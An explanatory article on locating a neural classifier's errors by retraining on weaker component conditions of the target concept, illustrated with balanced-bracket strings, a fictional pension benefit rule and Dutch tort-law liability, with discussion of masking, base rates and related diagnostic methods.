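# Diagnosing where a neural classifier fails by relabelling the task with weaker semantic properties

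## What relabelling with weaker properties is and how it locates an error

When a neural network keeps misclassifying examples of a concept, its overall score reveals little about which part of the concept causes the errors. One way to look for that part is to relabel the same examples according to a weaker property that the concept implies, then train a fresh copy of the network on them. For example, if a network fails to recognise correctly balanced brackets, a fresh copy can be trained on the same strings to recognise whether each has as many opening brackets as closing ones. If the copy also fails, counting is a likely source of the original errors. If it succeeds, the errors more likely come from something else that balance requires.

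The procedure has no settled name or single founding paper. Researchers have used it, or close variants of it, on legal rules, shape puzzles, image recognition and word meaning. The logic is the same each time and is easiest to follow on a task with few enough possible examples to count them all.

### Classifiers, labels and target concepts

A classifier assigns each input to a category. In supervised learning, people supply a training set of inputs paired with their correct categories, called labels. An optimisation procedure adjusts the neural network's weights until its answers match those labels. The measure of success is accuracy on a test set, which contains inputs held back from training.

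Training produces a decision rule, and several different rules may fit the same training set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network that was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons but learned to classify them by where the shape was in the picture. It did well on new pictures of the same kind but no better than chance once location no longer predicted the label. Location here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what the label means.

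The target concept is the category the original classifier was supposed to recognise. Suppose that it has a definition in the form of a conjunction:

T(x) if and only if P₁(x) and P₂(x) and … and Pₖ(x).

Each Pᵢ is a component condition. Everything in T satisfies Pᵢ, and so do some things outside T (otherwise the remaining conditions would add nothing), so Pᵢ is a weaker property than T. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea in terms of sets. The set of green balls is the intersection of the set of green objects and the set of balls, so both contain it. The networks in that paper are designed to discover which conditions are necessary, whereas relabelling starts with conditions that a person can already write down.

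An input outside the target concept fails at least one of the concept's conditions. An input that fails exactly one is a single-failure example, long known in concept-learning research as a near miss. For the concept "green ball", a red ball is a single-failure example. A red cup fails both conditions, so if a classifier rejects it, we can't tell which condition the classifier relied on.

### The procedure

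1. Write the target concept as a list of component conditions, and check that the list reproduces the original labels.
2. Choose one condition and label every input by that condition alone. This includes the negatives. An input outside the target concept may well have the weaker property, and its label then changes from no to yes.
3. Train the same architecture on the relabelled inputs, with the same settings and from fresh random weights. This is a relabelling run. Continuing from the old weights would mix the new task with whatever the failed network had already picked up.
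4. Do the same for the other conditions, and train again on the original label too, so that every run has a fair comparison. Repeat each run with several random starts.
5. Compare the results, both as overall scores and separately for each kind of negative example.

There are two ways to weaken the label in step 2. The one-property label keeps a single condition Pᵢ and drops the rest, which tests whether the network can learn Pᵢ alone. The leave-one-out label drops only Pᵢ, so an input is positive if it satisfies every other condition. This tests whether the network can learn the rest of the concept once Pᵢ is removed. The two kinds of label are equivalent when the concept has only two conditions, since dropping one leaves the other, but they can give very different results when it has three or more.

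### A worked example: strings of ten brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if each opening bracket pairs with a later closing one and the pairs nest properly. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as two conditions. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n.

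- Equal counts: o(n) = c(n).
- The prefix condition: o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n, so that no initial stretch of the string has more closing than opening brackets.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) draws each string as a path that steps up at every opening bracket and down at every closing one. Having equal numbers of opening and closing brackets means the path ends at its starting height, and the prefix condition means it never goes below that height.

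There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings of ten brackets. Of these, 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 have five of each kind, which is the sixth term of *Central binomial coefficients* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). OEIS also records that the same formula counts the paths that never go below zero, so the number of strings that satisfy the prefix condition is also 252. OEIS's *Catalan numbers* gives 42 strings that satisfy both conditions. This leaves 210 strings that satisfy only the equal-count condition, 210 that satisfy only the prefix condition, and 562 that satisfy neither.

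| Kind of string | Example | Number | Balanced? | Equal counts? | Prefix condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies both conditions | `(()(()()))` | 42 | yes | yes | yes |
| Fails only the prefix condition | `)()()()()(` | 210 | no | yes | no |
| Fails only equal counts | `(((()()())` | 210 | no | no | yes |
| Fails both | `))()(())))` | 562 | no | no | no |

A network that has learned to check only for equal counts would score about 89.3% on a class-balanced test, where half the strings are balanced and half are negatives drawn uniformly from the other 982. It would accept every balanced string and correctly reject the negatives with unequal counts, which make up 772 of the 982, or 78.6%. The score is the average of 100% and 78.6%. The network would misclassify all 210 strings that fail only the prefix condition and no others, though the score alone could suggest that it had mostly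 learned the task and made a few scattered mistakes.

If a network learns every condition except Pᵢ, and a fraction f of the negatives fail Pᵢ alone, its class-balanced score is 1 − f/2. For the strings of ten brackets, f is 210/982. For strings of forty, f falls to about 12%, and a network with the same gap scores 94.0%.

Relabelling by the prefix condition exposes a network that only counts brackets. The 210 strings that fail only equal counts change from no to yes, while the 210 that fail only the prefix condition stay negative. A network that checks only for equal counts now accepts 42 of the 252 positives and wrongly accepts 210 of the 772 negatives. Its class-balanced score is 44.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A network that does well on this label must have learned something about the order of the brackets.

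The network may not have learned the whole prefix condition, though. Every string that satisfies the condition begins with an opening bracket, and a network that looked only at the first symbol would score 83.2% on the new label. Li and colleagues found 18 small networks that judged a certain class of unfamiliar strings by almost exactly this heuristic. A network trained on the new label can also learn shortcuts, so its errors deserve the same inspection as those of the original network.

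A third condition shows how the two kinds of label differ. Suppose the rule also caps nesting depth, so that opening brackets may not outnumber closing ones by more than three in any prefix. Of the 42 balanced strings, 34 meet this condition. The one-property label for the cap makes 792 of the 1,024 strings positive, and training on it tests whether the network can track depth at all. The leave-one-out label, which drops the cap and keeps the other two conditions, differs from the full rule on only eight strings, so learning it is nearly the same task as learning the full rule.

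Of the 232 strings that break the cap, all but those eight also break another condition, so a network that had never learned the cap would still score 99.6% on a class-balanced test. This is an example of masking, where a network doesn't learn a condition because most negatives also fail other conditions and ignoring it therefore lowers accuracy only slightly. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021) reports the same pattern for legal rules, where networks reached accuracies around 99% without learning all the conditions.

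Checking every case is practical only for small examples, and a sampled test can miss errors that a full check would catch. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) audited transformers (the architecture behind current language models) in a form that converts to readable code. It found a bracket-matching program that gave a wrong answer at a length its training had covered.

### Reading the results

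| Result of the runs | What it suggests | What else might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One weaker property fails and the others succeed | That condition is hard for this architecture on these inputs, and is the first suspect for the original errors | Too few or too uniform positives for that label, an unlucky random start, inconsistent labels for that condition |
| Every weaker property succeeds, but the target concept still fails | The network has trouble combining the conditions, or the original labels gave it little reason to learn one of them | Easier class proportions in the weaker labels, shortcuts that work for a single property only |
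| No weaker property succeeds | The cause is common to all runs: the encoding of the inputs, the size of the network, the amount of data, the training settings or a bug | A list of conditions that cuts the concept up badly |

When a network fails to learn one of the weaker properties, the run establishes only that the property is hard to learn. Examining the original network's mistakes can settle whether this difficulty caused them. If the prefix condition is the cause, the mistakes should fall mainly among strings that break only that condition. If they fall among strings with unequal counts, the diagnosis is wrong, or at least incomplete.

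The second row of the table is the most ambiguous because it covers two different faults. The network may have difficulty computing several conditions and combining them, or the fault may be masking, where the network could have learned the missing condition but didn't need to. Single-failure examples help to tell these apart. A network with a masked condition accepts nearly all the examples that fail only that condition and handles the other kinds well, whereas difficulty with combining should spread errors across several kinds. The remedy for masking is to add more single-failure examples to the training set. A larger or different network may fix difficulty with combining.

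A successful relabelling run is also stronger evidence than a failed one. Once shortcuts have been ruled out, a success shows that this architecture can learn the property from these inputs. A failed run might have succeeded with longer training or another random start. If the fresh run on the original label succeeds, the first network's failure may have been due to chance, in which case there is no faulty condition to find.

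### Correcting for base rates

The base rate is the share of examples that carry the positive label, and relabelling changes it. Only 4.1% of the ten-bracket strings are balanced, while each of the weaker properties holds for 24.6% of them. A network that always answers "no" is therefore right 95.9% of the time on the full label and 75.4% of the time on either weaker one. The network has learned nothing in either case, so its lower accuracy on the weaker properties is not evidence that they are harder to learn.

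Ranking networks by plain accuracy can even put a worse one above a better one. Over all 1,024 strings, the network that has learned equal counts, which is half the definition, is right 79.5% of the time, 16 percentage points below a network that has learned none of the definition.

Balanced accuracy fixes this part of the problem. It averages the share of positives that the network accepts and the share of negatives that it rejects, so any constant answer scores 50% whatever the base rate. The 89.3% above is a balanced accuracy.

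It corrects the scoring but not the training. Under the weaker label the network still trains on six times as many positive examples, 252 against 42, and may do better for that reason alone. The ratio grows with string length. At forty brackets, there are 21 times as many strings with equal counts as balanced ones, and always answering "no" scores 99.4% on the full label and 87.5% on the weaker ones. A fair comparison needs training sets with the same number of positives and the same number of negatives for every label. Researchers can also add a control label, a meaningless grouping with the same number and size of classes as the meaningful one, to measure how much of an apparent advantage comes from the class proportions.

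Matching the totals is not enough, because the mix of negatives also affects the score. With 42 strings from each of the four kinds in the table, the same network that checks only for equal counts scores 83.3% on the full label instead of 89.3%. It would score 50% if every negative failed only the prefix condition, and 100% if no negative failed only that condition. A balanced accuracy therefore means little without a statement of where the negatives came from.

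Purely random strings are a poor source of them. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) points out that uniformly random bracket strings are mostly unbalanced and easier to check, and describes a generator that avoids this. Two thirds of its strings start out balanced and one third start out random. With probability one half, the generator then swaps some randomly chosen pairs of brackets. Independently, with probability one half, it flips some brackets to the opposite kind. A swap never changes the counts, so a swap that spoils a balanced string always violates only the prefix condition. A single flip in a balanced string always makes the counts unequal.

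### What the diagnosis assumes

The reasoning above takes five things for granted, and in practice any of them can fail.

1. The definition is correct. A plausible but wrong definition of balance is "equal counts, and the first bracket opens", which admits `())(()`. Comparing the conjunction of the conditions with the original labels catches mistakes of this sort, provided that the data contain such strings. A subtler difficulty is that a concept can have several correct definitions. One can define balance without mentioning equal counts at all, by requiring that no prefix has more closing brackets and no suffix has more opening ones. The two requirements together force the counts to be equal. Somebody who started from that definition would run different relabelled tasks and could never arrive at "the network cannot count" as a diagnosis. The procedure finds faults only along the lines where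 its user has cut the concept.

2. Necessary conditions exist. Some concepts are unions of cases instead. Perreault and colleagues give the example "green ball or blue stick", where each part is sufficient for the whole and neither is necessary. Labelling by one part gives a narrower category than the target, and the argument from weaker properties no longer applies. For other concepts people cannot agree on any list of conditions.

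3. The labels are consistent. If annotators gave different labels to similar inputs, a run may fail because of the labels and not because of the property. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (2016) shows that even with a faultless learning algorithm one cannot in general distinguish automatically between errors that come from wrong labels and errors that come from a representation too poor to express the concept. A person can often tell by looking, and the conflict fits in a small set of examples: at most two more than the number of features for a consistent linear classifier, and at most two in all for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest known example. Relabelling adds a twist of its own. A computer program can often generate the weaker labels without a single mistake while the original labels came from people, and then a weaker property may look easier just because its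 labels are cleaner.

4. The data contain single-failure examples. This one is a matter of logic. The leave-one-out label for a condition differs from the original label on exactly those examples that fail that condition alone. If there are none, no label changes, and the "new" run is the old run over again. The same holds for the one-property label when every negative fails every condition.

5. A retrained network is evidence about the failed one. The two share an architecture and a set of inputs, but they are different networks, and they may have arrived at different rules.

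The fifth assumption is the hardest to check in a single case, but the bracket task provides direct evidence on it. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on strings of up to forty brackets. They left out every string that has equal counts but breaks the prefix condition, so counting alone was enough for a perfect score. All 270 reached at least 99% on ordinary validation data. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings of the kind they had left out.

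Sixty-six of the networks, or 24%, accepted all 1,000 strings, as a network that only counts would. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of the strings, including three that rejected them all. Depth had a large effect, since 61 of the 66 networks that accepted everything had one layer and none had two. Chance also mattered, since changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data could shift the share of correct answers on these strings by more than 90 percentage points.

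A network trained on the relabelled task may perform differently from the failed network for reasons unrelated to the label, even with the same architecture and inputs. Training many networks per label and comparing the full spread of results helps guard against this. The comparison supports claims about what networks of this kind tend to learn, but it is much weaker evidence about the particular network that failed, unless that network's own errors fit the pattern.

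Wang and Murfet's experiments on the same task raise a further difficulty for matched samples. They trained 100 networks on each of three versions of the training set. On the original version, the networks correctly rejected 31.0% of the left-out kind of string on average. When they added "almost nested" strings, which would be balanced but for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, all 100 networks became counters and rejected 0.4% on average. When they instead added "almost equal" strings, whose counts are off by one extra pair of brackets, the average rose to 49.7%. Both rules reject all the added strings, so none of these strings favoured one rule over the other.

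The mix of negative examples can thus steer a network towards a rule even when no label favours one candidate rule over another. Discarding or generating examples to equalise base rates changes that mix and may change the outcome. Drawing several matched samples and checking that the result holds across them partly guards against this.

### Ablation and sorting errors by attribute

Ordinary ablation removes parts of the network, whereas relabelling removes parts of the concept. Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a small region of a brain and observe which abilities suffer. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits with 94.64% accuracy, then disabled its units one at a time. Disabling one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and removed most of the network's ability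 to recognise 1, 4, 7 and 9. Disabling another lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of the digit 5. Such findings locate a function inside a trained network, but connecting that function to a condition in a definition also requires test examples that isolate the condition, and results on those examples can differ from results on ordinary ones. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in their bracket classifiers, which select the symbols a transformer draws on, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average. Accuracy on strings that fail only the prefix condition changed substantially, and in some networks it improved.

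Sorting errors by attribute is closer to relabelling, and it requires no retraining. In *Towards Transparent Systems*, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014) take a trained image classifier and separate the images it gets right from those it gets wrong. People have already annotated the images with yes-or-no attributes, such as "blonde hair" or "lives in forest". An algorithm clusters the mistakes and describes each cluster by a few attributes that its members share and that correctly classified images tend to lack. The result is what they call a specification sheet, a list of circumstances in which the system is likely to fail. They built such sheets for a recogniser of 60 public figures and another of 37 animal species. *Accountable Error Characterization* (2021) applies a similar idea to sentiment prediction, using a second classifier that learns from features people can understand to predict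 when the first will be wrong.

The attributes on such a sheet need not be part of any definition. Harsh lighting, for example, is not part of the definition of Nicolas Cage, but it may well explain why a system fails to recognise him. The method can therefore cover more kinds of attribute than relabelling can. It also does not depend on the fifth assumption, because it examines the classifier that failed. However, it only finds correlations. An attribute can accompany errors because it is hard to detect, because the training set had few examples of it, or because it often occurs with something else that is hard.

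Where the component conditions are known, they can serve as the attributes. Sorting the equal-counts network's mistakes by these conditions puts all 210 under "fails only the prefix condition", and it takes almost no computation and no retraining. The sorting doesn't show whether the architecture could have learned the prefix condition from those strings, but a relabelling run tests that directly.

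## Legal rules: a benefit claim and a duty to repair damage

A legal rule usually has its conditions written down, so nobody has to guess how to divide it up. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, used this to examine networks that decided claims for an invented welfare benefit. Lawyers call a concept open-textured when its wording leaves some cases unsettled. Supporters of neural networks hoped that a network could learn such concepts from past decisions without anyone analysing the concepts first.

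Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* and added an example from Dutch law. Both studies relied mainly on a test set that isolates a single condition. Neither kept the inputs fixed and changed only the labels. One of the 2021 experiments replaces the rule with a weaker one, but it also changes several other things.

### The benefit and its data

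The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. A person is eligible only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. The person is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The person paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The person is the patient's spouse.
4. The person is not absent from the UK.
5. The person's capital does not exceed £3,000.
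6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve features determine eligibility: age, sex, five yearly contributions, marriage to the patient, absence, capital, patient type and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features, for a total of 64. The benefit is fictional because, in a poorly understood area of real law, nobody could have compared what the network learned with the true rule.

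Steging, Renooij and colleagues (2023), in *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, rank the conditions by expected difficulty, from easiest to hardest: marriage, absence, capital, contributions, age and distance. Distance comes last because neither of its two features is informative alone. A spouse who lives 20 miles away meets the condition if the patient is an in-patient, but not if the patient is an out-patient.

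Both studies used two kinds of data, which the 2021 paper calls type A and type B. Half the cases in each type are eligible. In type A, the ineligible half consists of six equal groups. The generator makes every case in a group break the same condition and fills in the remaining features at random, so most ineligible cases break several conditions (4.1 on average). In type B, every ineligible case breaks exactly one condition and meets the other five.

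### A 99% score with two conditions missing

Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers, on 2,400 type A cases. They correctly classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new type A cases, respectively.

To test what the networks had learned about the age condition, Bench-Capon built cases that met the other five conditions and varied the person's age from 0 to 100, for both sexes. A correct network would switch from "no" to "yes" at 60 for women and 65 for men. The networks with one and two hidden layers output "yes" at almost every age, including childhood. The network with three hidden layers, which had the lowest overall score, did respond to age, but it switched to "yes" at far too young an age, and its thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. When Bench-Capon varied distance and patient type in the same way, all three networks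 output "yes" for every case.

The explanation is masking, and Bench-Capon worked out how strong it could be. Take 1,200 ineligible cases, with 200 designed to break each condition, and suppose that a case breaks each of the other conditions half the time. A network that has learned only the marriage condition correctly rejects the 200 cases designed to break it and half of the remaining 1,000, or 700 in all. With two conditions it rejects 1,000, with three 1,125 and with four 1,175. In general, a network that has learned k of the six conditions wrongly accepts

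1,200 × (6 − k)/6 × (1/2)ᵏ

of the ineligible cases. For k = 4 that is 25. Since the network also accepts all 1,200 eligible cases, it makes 25 mistakes in 2,400 and scores 98.95%, which is almost exactly what the real networks scored.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij turned Bench-Capon's age and distance probes into test sets of 40,000 cases each. Only the age condition can fail in the age-gender set, and only the distance condition can fail in the patient-distance set. They repeated the data generation, training and testing 50 times. The table gives the average accuracies for networks with one hidden layer.

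| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age-gender test | Patient-distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A cases | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 type B cases | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 type A cases | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 type B cases | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The first row confirms the 1993 result. In the third row, twenty times as much data of the same type raises the ordinary score to 99.8%, but both conditions remain largely unlearned.

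The two isolating tests have different base rates, so their scores need different baselines. Half the patient-distance cases are eligible, so a network that accepts everyone scores 50%, as the networks in the first row did. In the age-gender set only 42.5% are eligible, so accepting everyone would score 42.5%. A score of 52% therefore means the networks responded to age a little, doing about as well as a network that rejected only five-year-olds and ten-year-olds. The age-gender test is also a weak test of whether the networks use sex, because eligibility differs by sex only between the ages of 60 and 65. A network that applied the age of 60 to everybody would score 97.5%.

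### How few cases could have taught the missing conditions

Bench-Capon's assumption of even odds understates the masking in the replication's data. The feature ranges published with the replication allow a more exact calculation, which the paper does not make. Each yearly contribution is equally likely to be paid or unpaid, so a random person has paid at least four out of five with probability 6/32, or about 19%. Capital ranges from 0 to 10,000, and about 30% of random cases fall below the limit. The marriage and absence conditions each have a 50% chance of being met. The chance that a random case meets all four conditions is therefore about 1.4%, compared with 6.25% under Bench-Capon's assumption.

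A network that had learned those four conditions perfectly but nothing about age or distance would thus make about six mistakes in 2,400 type A cases, for a score of 99.77%. The networks trained on 50,000 type A cases did hardly better, scoring between 99.78% and 99.80%.

By the same calculation, only about nine of the 1,200 ineligible cases in a small type A training set fail exactly one condition. One or two fail only the age condition, and about one fails only the distance condition. A type A training set of 50,000 has roughly 29 age-only failures and 22 distance-only failures. A small type B set has 200 of each.

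But masking can't be the whole explanation, because all six conditions are about equally well hidden in type A data, with between one and three single-failure examples each in the small set. A network could have ignored the marriage condition with as little loss of accuracy as the distance condition. Masking explains why the networks could leave out conditions while losing very little accuracy, and the difficulty ranking is a plausible reason why they left out these two.

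Results from other learning methods support this reading, since the methods had trouble with different conditions. The condition a method misses therefore depends on the method as well as on the data. In the attempts on the benefit data that Steging and colleagues describe, a program called HeRo, which learns rules with exceptions, reached high accuracy with rules that never mentioned contributions. A method in which an expert explains misclassified cases also had the most trouble with contributions, although six explanations were enough to produce very accurate rules. A third method, which looks for features that often occur together, had trouble with distance and patient type.

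The type B column also suggests that the diagnosis of two missing conditions is incomplete. A network that ignored exactly two conditions would wrongly accept a third of the ineligible type B cases and score 83.3%. The networks trained on 2,400 type A cases scored 72.39%, so they accepted more than half of the ineligible cases, assuming they accepted all the eligible ones. They must have learned some of the other four conditions badly too. Neither study included tests that isolate any of those four, so the results don't show which ones.

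### Changing the negatives

Training on type B data is the direct remedy for masking. In 1993, it left type A test scores unchanged at 99.25% for the network with one hidden layer and 99.00% for the network with two. It raised their type B test scores from 72.25% to 97.91% and from 76.67% to 98.08%, respectively. The network with three hidden layers never scored much above 80%.

The age curve also improved. The retrained network correctly treated the difference between men and women as five years, but it accepted women from 45 and men from 50. Its distance threshold was also too lenient, as it accepted out-patients' spouses from 40 miles. In a later commentary on the 1993 paper, Verheij notes that Bench-Capon did not explain the wrong ages, and asks whether the learning rule or a small bug produced them. The balance of the data may explain them. Among the type B cases that meet the other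 five conditions, 1,200 people are old enough and only 200 are too young, so a network with an imprecise age threshold makes fewer mistakes by accepting too many people. In the replication, networks trained on 50,000 type B cases switched at 60 for women and 65 for men.

The first and second rows of the table share the same rule, 64 features, number of cases, share of eligible cases and network. They differ only in the ineligible cases. Accuracy on the patient-distance test rises from 50% in the first row to 86% in the second, and from 64% to 97% with the larger training sets. The architecture can therefore learn the distance condition even with the noise features and the other five conditions present, provided that the training data make that condition useful for classification.

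Bench-Capon was cautious about using the remedy in practice. Someone who doesn't know the conditions can't construct single-failure examples, and can't tell from the score whether an existing data set contains enough of them. Bench-Capon thought real claims might plausibly resemble type B data, since people tend to apply for a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it and would then fail at most one or two conditions, but considered this too uncertain to rely on.

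### Changing the rule

Steging, Renooij and Verheij also tried a simpler benefit, in the experiment closest to a relabelling run. They weakened the definition of eligibility by dropping four of its six conditions and keeping only the two suspect ones, age and distance.

The networks learned the two-condition rule well. With one hidden layer and 50,000 type A cases, they scored 99.7% on the age-gender test and 97.8% on the patient-distance test, compared with 60% and 64% under the full rule. Training on type B cases made little further difference, presumably because with only two conditions a type A case can break at most one more condition than a type B case.

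These networks learned the two conditions, so the conditions were learnable. But this experiment doesn't show that the original failure lay in the training signal, because the label was not the only thing that changed. The researchers also removed all 52 noise features and eight of the twelve relevant ones, leaving age, sex, patient type and distance, and generated new cases to suit the new rule. A network with 64 inputs might have failed because it could not pick out the four that mattered, and the simplified experiment would have produced the same result. The type B comparison rules this out because it kept all 64 features.

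A clean run would change only the label and keep the original type A cases, all 64 features, the network and the training settings. Based on the feature ranges, about 56% of the cases would be positive, so the base rate would hardly change. In a set of 2,400, about 350 cases would break only the age condition and about 230 only the distance condition, compared with one or two of each under the full rule.

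Even this run could be misleading. The generator built the type A cases around the old rule, so most people who meet the age and distance conditions also meet the other four. A network could use those four as a shortcut and reach a balanced accuracy of about 94% on the new label without having learned anything about age or distance.

The isolating test sets avoid this problem because everybody in them meets the other four conditions. A network that relied on the shortcut would accept everyone and score 42.5% on the age-gender test and 50% on the patient-distance test. Relabelling a fixed set of inputs keeps the comparison fair, but it also preserves any correlations the old label left in them.

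### Using the right features without the right rule

It would take less work to check which features a network relies on. Bench-Capon tried a version of this by training a network in reverse, with the decision as its input and the 64 features as its outputs. A feature unrelated to the decision should come out at about 0.5. Marriage came out at 0.995 and absence at 0.016, as they should. But two noise features deviated further from 0.5 than sex did, and distance came out at 0.56. The method cannot detect the distance condition because distance and patient type matter only in combination.

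Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the check with two modern methods in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*. SHAP divides a network's output among the input features with a formula from game theory, and LIME approximates the network around a single case with a simple linear model. SHAP revealed the problem in networks trained on 2,400 type A cases, where sex and patient type were not among the twenty most influential features and distance had about as much influence as the noise.

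For networks trained on 50,000 type A cases, the list of influential features did not reveal the failure. Distance and patient type had a large influence on the output, and the only relevant feature with a small influence was sex, which rarely matters. This result alone would suggest that the networks had learned the rule, but their accuracy on the patient-distance test was 64%. They used both features but combined them wrongly. A list of influential features can therefore reveal that a condition is missing, but it cannot confirm that a network has learned one.

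### A duty to repair damage

The Dutch example uses a real rule and is small enough to count completely. Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code determine when a person who commits a wrongful act must repair the damage. The replication expresses them with ten yes-or-no features:

duty = cau ∧ (ico ∨ ila ∨ ift) ∧ (vun ∨ (vst ∧ ¬jus) ∨ (vrt ∧ ¬jus)) ∧ dmg ∧ ¬(vst ∧ ¬prp)

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The formula has five component conditions:

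- Causation (cau): the act caused the damage.
- Imputability: the person is answerable for the act, because of fault (ift), by law (ila) or by common opinion (ico).
- Unlawfulness: the act broke an unwritten rule of proper conduct (vun), or it broke a statutory duty (vst) or infringed a right (vrt) without a ground of justification (jus).
- Damage (dmg): somebody suffered damage.
- Purpose: if the act broke a statutory duty, that duty exists to prevent this kind of damage (prp).

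Ten such features make 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair exists in 112 of them. Dropping one condition at a time gives the leave-one-out labels in the next table. The counts come from evaluating the formula on every case, and the papers do not report them in this form.

| Condition dropped | Positive cases | Cases that fail only this condition | Expected number among 250 negatives | Score of a network that ignores only this condition |
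|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | 224 | 112 | 31 | 93.9% |
| Damage | 224 | 112 | 31 | 93.9% |
| Unlawfulness | 168 | 56 | 15 | 96.9% |
| Purpose | 154 | 42 | 12 | 97.7% |
| Imputability | 128 | 16 | 4 | 99.1% |

The scores assume a test set that is half positive, with negatives drawn evenly from the 912. The fourth column matters because the smaller training sets in the replication had 500 cases, half of them negative, and only about four of those 500 could teach a network that imputability matters.

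Imputability is hard to notice because it rarely fails on its own. Any one of three grounds satisfies it, so it fails in only 128 of the 1,024 cases, and in 112 of those another condition fails too.

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* appears to swap the labels "unlawfulness" and "imputability". It calls the condition made up of ico, ila and ift "unlawfulness", and the one with vun, vst, vrt and jus "imputability". But under Article 6:162, as Steging and colleagues translate it, an act is imputable if it results from fault or from a cause for which the person is answerable by law or common opinion.

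The sizes of the test sets confirm the mix-up. An isolating test set for a condition contains every case that meets the other four, which are exactly the positive cases of the leave-one-out label. The paper's imputability set has 128 cases and its unlawfulness set has 168. These sizes match the statute's use of the words, not the formula's numbering, so the experiments tested what their names suggest. Steging's (2022) lecture slides, *Responsible AI*, list imputability as the second condition, in line with the statute.

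### What the tort-law networks learned

The next table compares the average results of the networks trained on 500 cases with those of a hypothetical network that ignores imputability but has learned everything else.

| Test set | Ignores only imputability (calculated) | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half positive, half negative | 99.1% | 98.45% | 99.03% | 98.23% |
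| All 1,024 cases | 98.4% | 97.24% | 98.27% | 96.83% |
| Imputability set | 87.5% | 91.22% | 94.38% | 91.45% |
| Unlawfulness set | 100% | 92.80% | 95.71% | 92.96% |

The real networks did worse overall than the hypothetical one but better on imputability, so they had learned something about imputability and also made mistakes elsewhere. The network with three hidden layers scored 96.83% on all 1,024 cases, which means about 32 mistakes. If all 32 were negatives that it wrongly accepted, its score on the half-and-half test would be 98.2%, close to the reported 98.23%. Mistakes on positive cases would have lowered that score much more, so practically all the errors were wrong acceptances.

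An accuracy of 91.45% on the imputability set then means that these networks wrongly accepted about 11 of the 16 cases in which imputability fails, or about 68%. On the unlawfulness set, they wrongly accepted about 12 of the 56 cases in which unlawfulness fails, or about 21%. The raw accuracies are still similar, 91% and 93%, because the base rates differ. A network that accepts everything scores 87.5% on the first set and 66.7% on the second.

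The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that the networks "largely ignored the concept of imputability". It bases this on the average output of the networks with three hidden layers on cases where imputability fails, which it gives as 0.875. That average is too high to fit the accuracy of 91.45%. If the networks accepted 11 of the 16 cases with an output of 1 and rejected the rest with outputs just under one half, the average would be only about 0.84. A single network would average 0.875 if it accepted 14 of the 16 cases, and its accuracy on the set would be 89.1%. Similarly, a single network would produce the paper's figure for unlawfulness, 0.018, if it accepted one case in 56. Both figures appear to come from one run rather than 50.

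The slides have the same problem. They give the same accuracy of 91.45% and a Matthews correlation of 0.2582, a measure that is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the truth. A network with 91.45% accuracy on this set and no rejected positives would have a correlation of about 0.54. Calculating the correlation from the 0.875 gives exactly 0.2582 if positives and negatives are treated as equally numerous, but the set has seven times as many positives as negatives. The networks learned imputability less well than unlawfulness, but the published numbers make the gap look larger than the accuracies support.

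Larger training sets removed the problem. After training on 5,000 cases, the networks with one and two hidden layers scored 100% on every test, and those with three came close. Cases that fail only imputability would make up about 44 of the 2,500 negatives. This shows that the architecture can represent the whole rule. The result is weak evidence of generalisation, because the training set covered all 1,024 possible cases, and the researchers note that a lookup table would do as well.

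### When conditions overlap and have exceptions

The benefit's six conditions use separate features, so one can vary the features of one condition without affecting the others. In the Dutch rule, however, breaking a statutory duty (vst) both helps to make an act unlawful and makes the purpose condition apply. A test set for unlawfulness must therefore exclude any combination of prp and the features that define unlawfulness that fails the purpose condition. This leaves 24 of the 32 combinations of these five features. The test still isolates unlawfulness, but on a restricted set of cases.

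Because of the overlap, a person can escape liability under the formula by breaking an additional law. Of the 42 cases that fail only the purpose condition, 35 involve another wrong that would be enough for liability by itself, such as the unjustified infringement of a right. Changing vst from "yes" to "no" in any of these 35 cases creates a duty to repair. A network that learned that more wrongs mean more liability would misclassify them, and its errors would show up as a failure on the purpose condition.

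Such errors are faults in the network only if the formula captures the law correctly. Article 6:163 removes the duty to repair when the violated norm was not meant to protect against the damage, but a person who also violated a different norm may still have to repair it. The formula may also treat justification too narrowly. Read literally, Article 6:162 lets a ground of justification excuse all three kinds of wrong, but the formula applies it only to violations of statutory duties and rights. Extending it to violations of unwritten rules would reduce the number of positive cases from 112 to 70.

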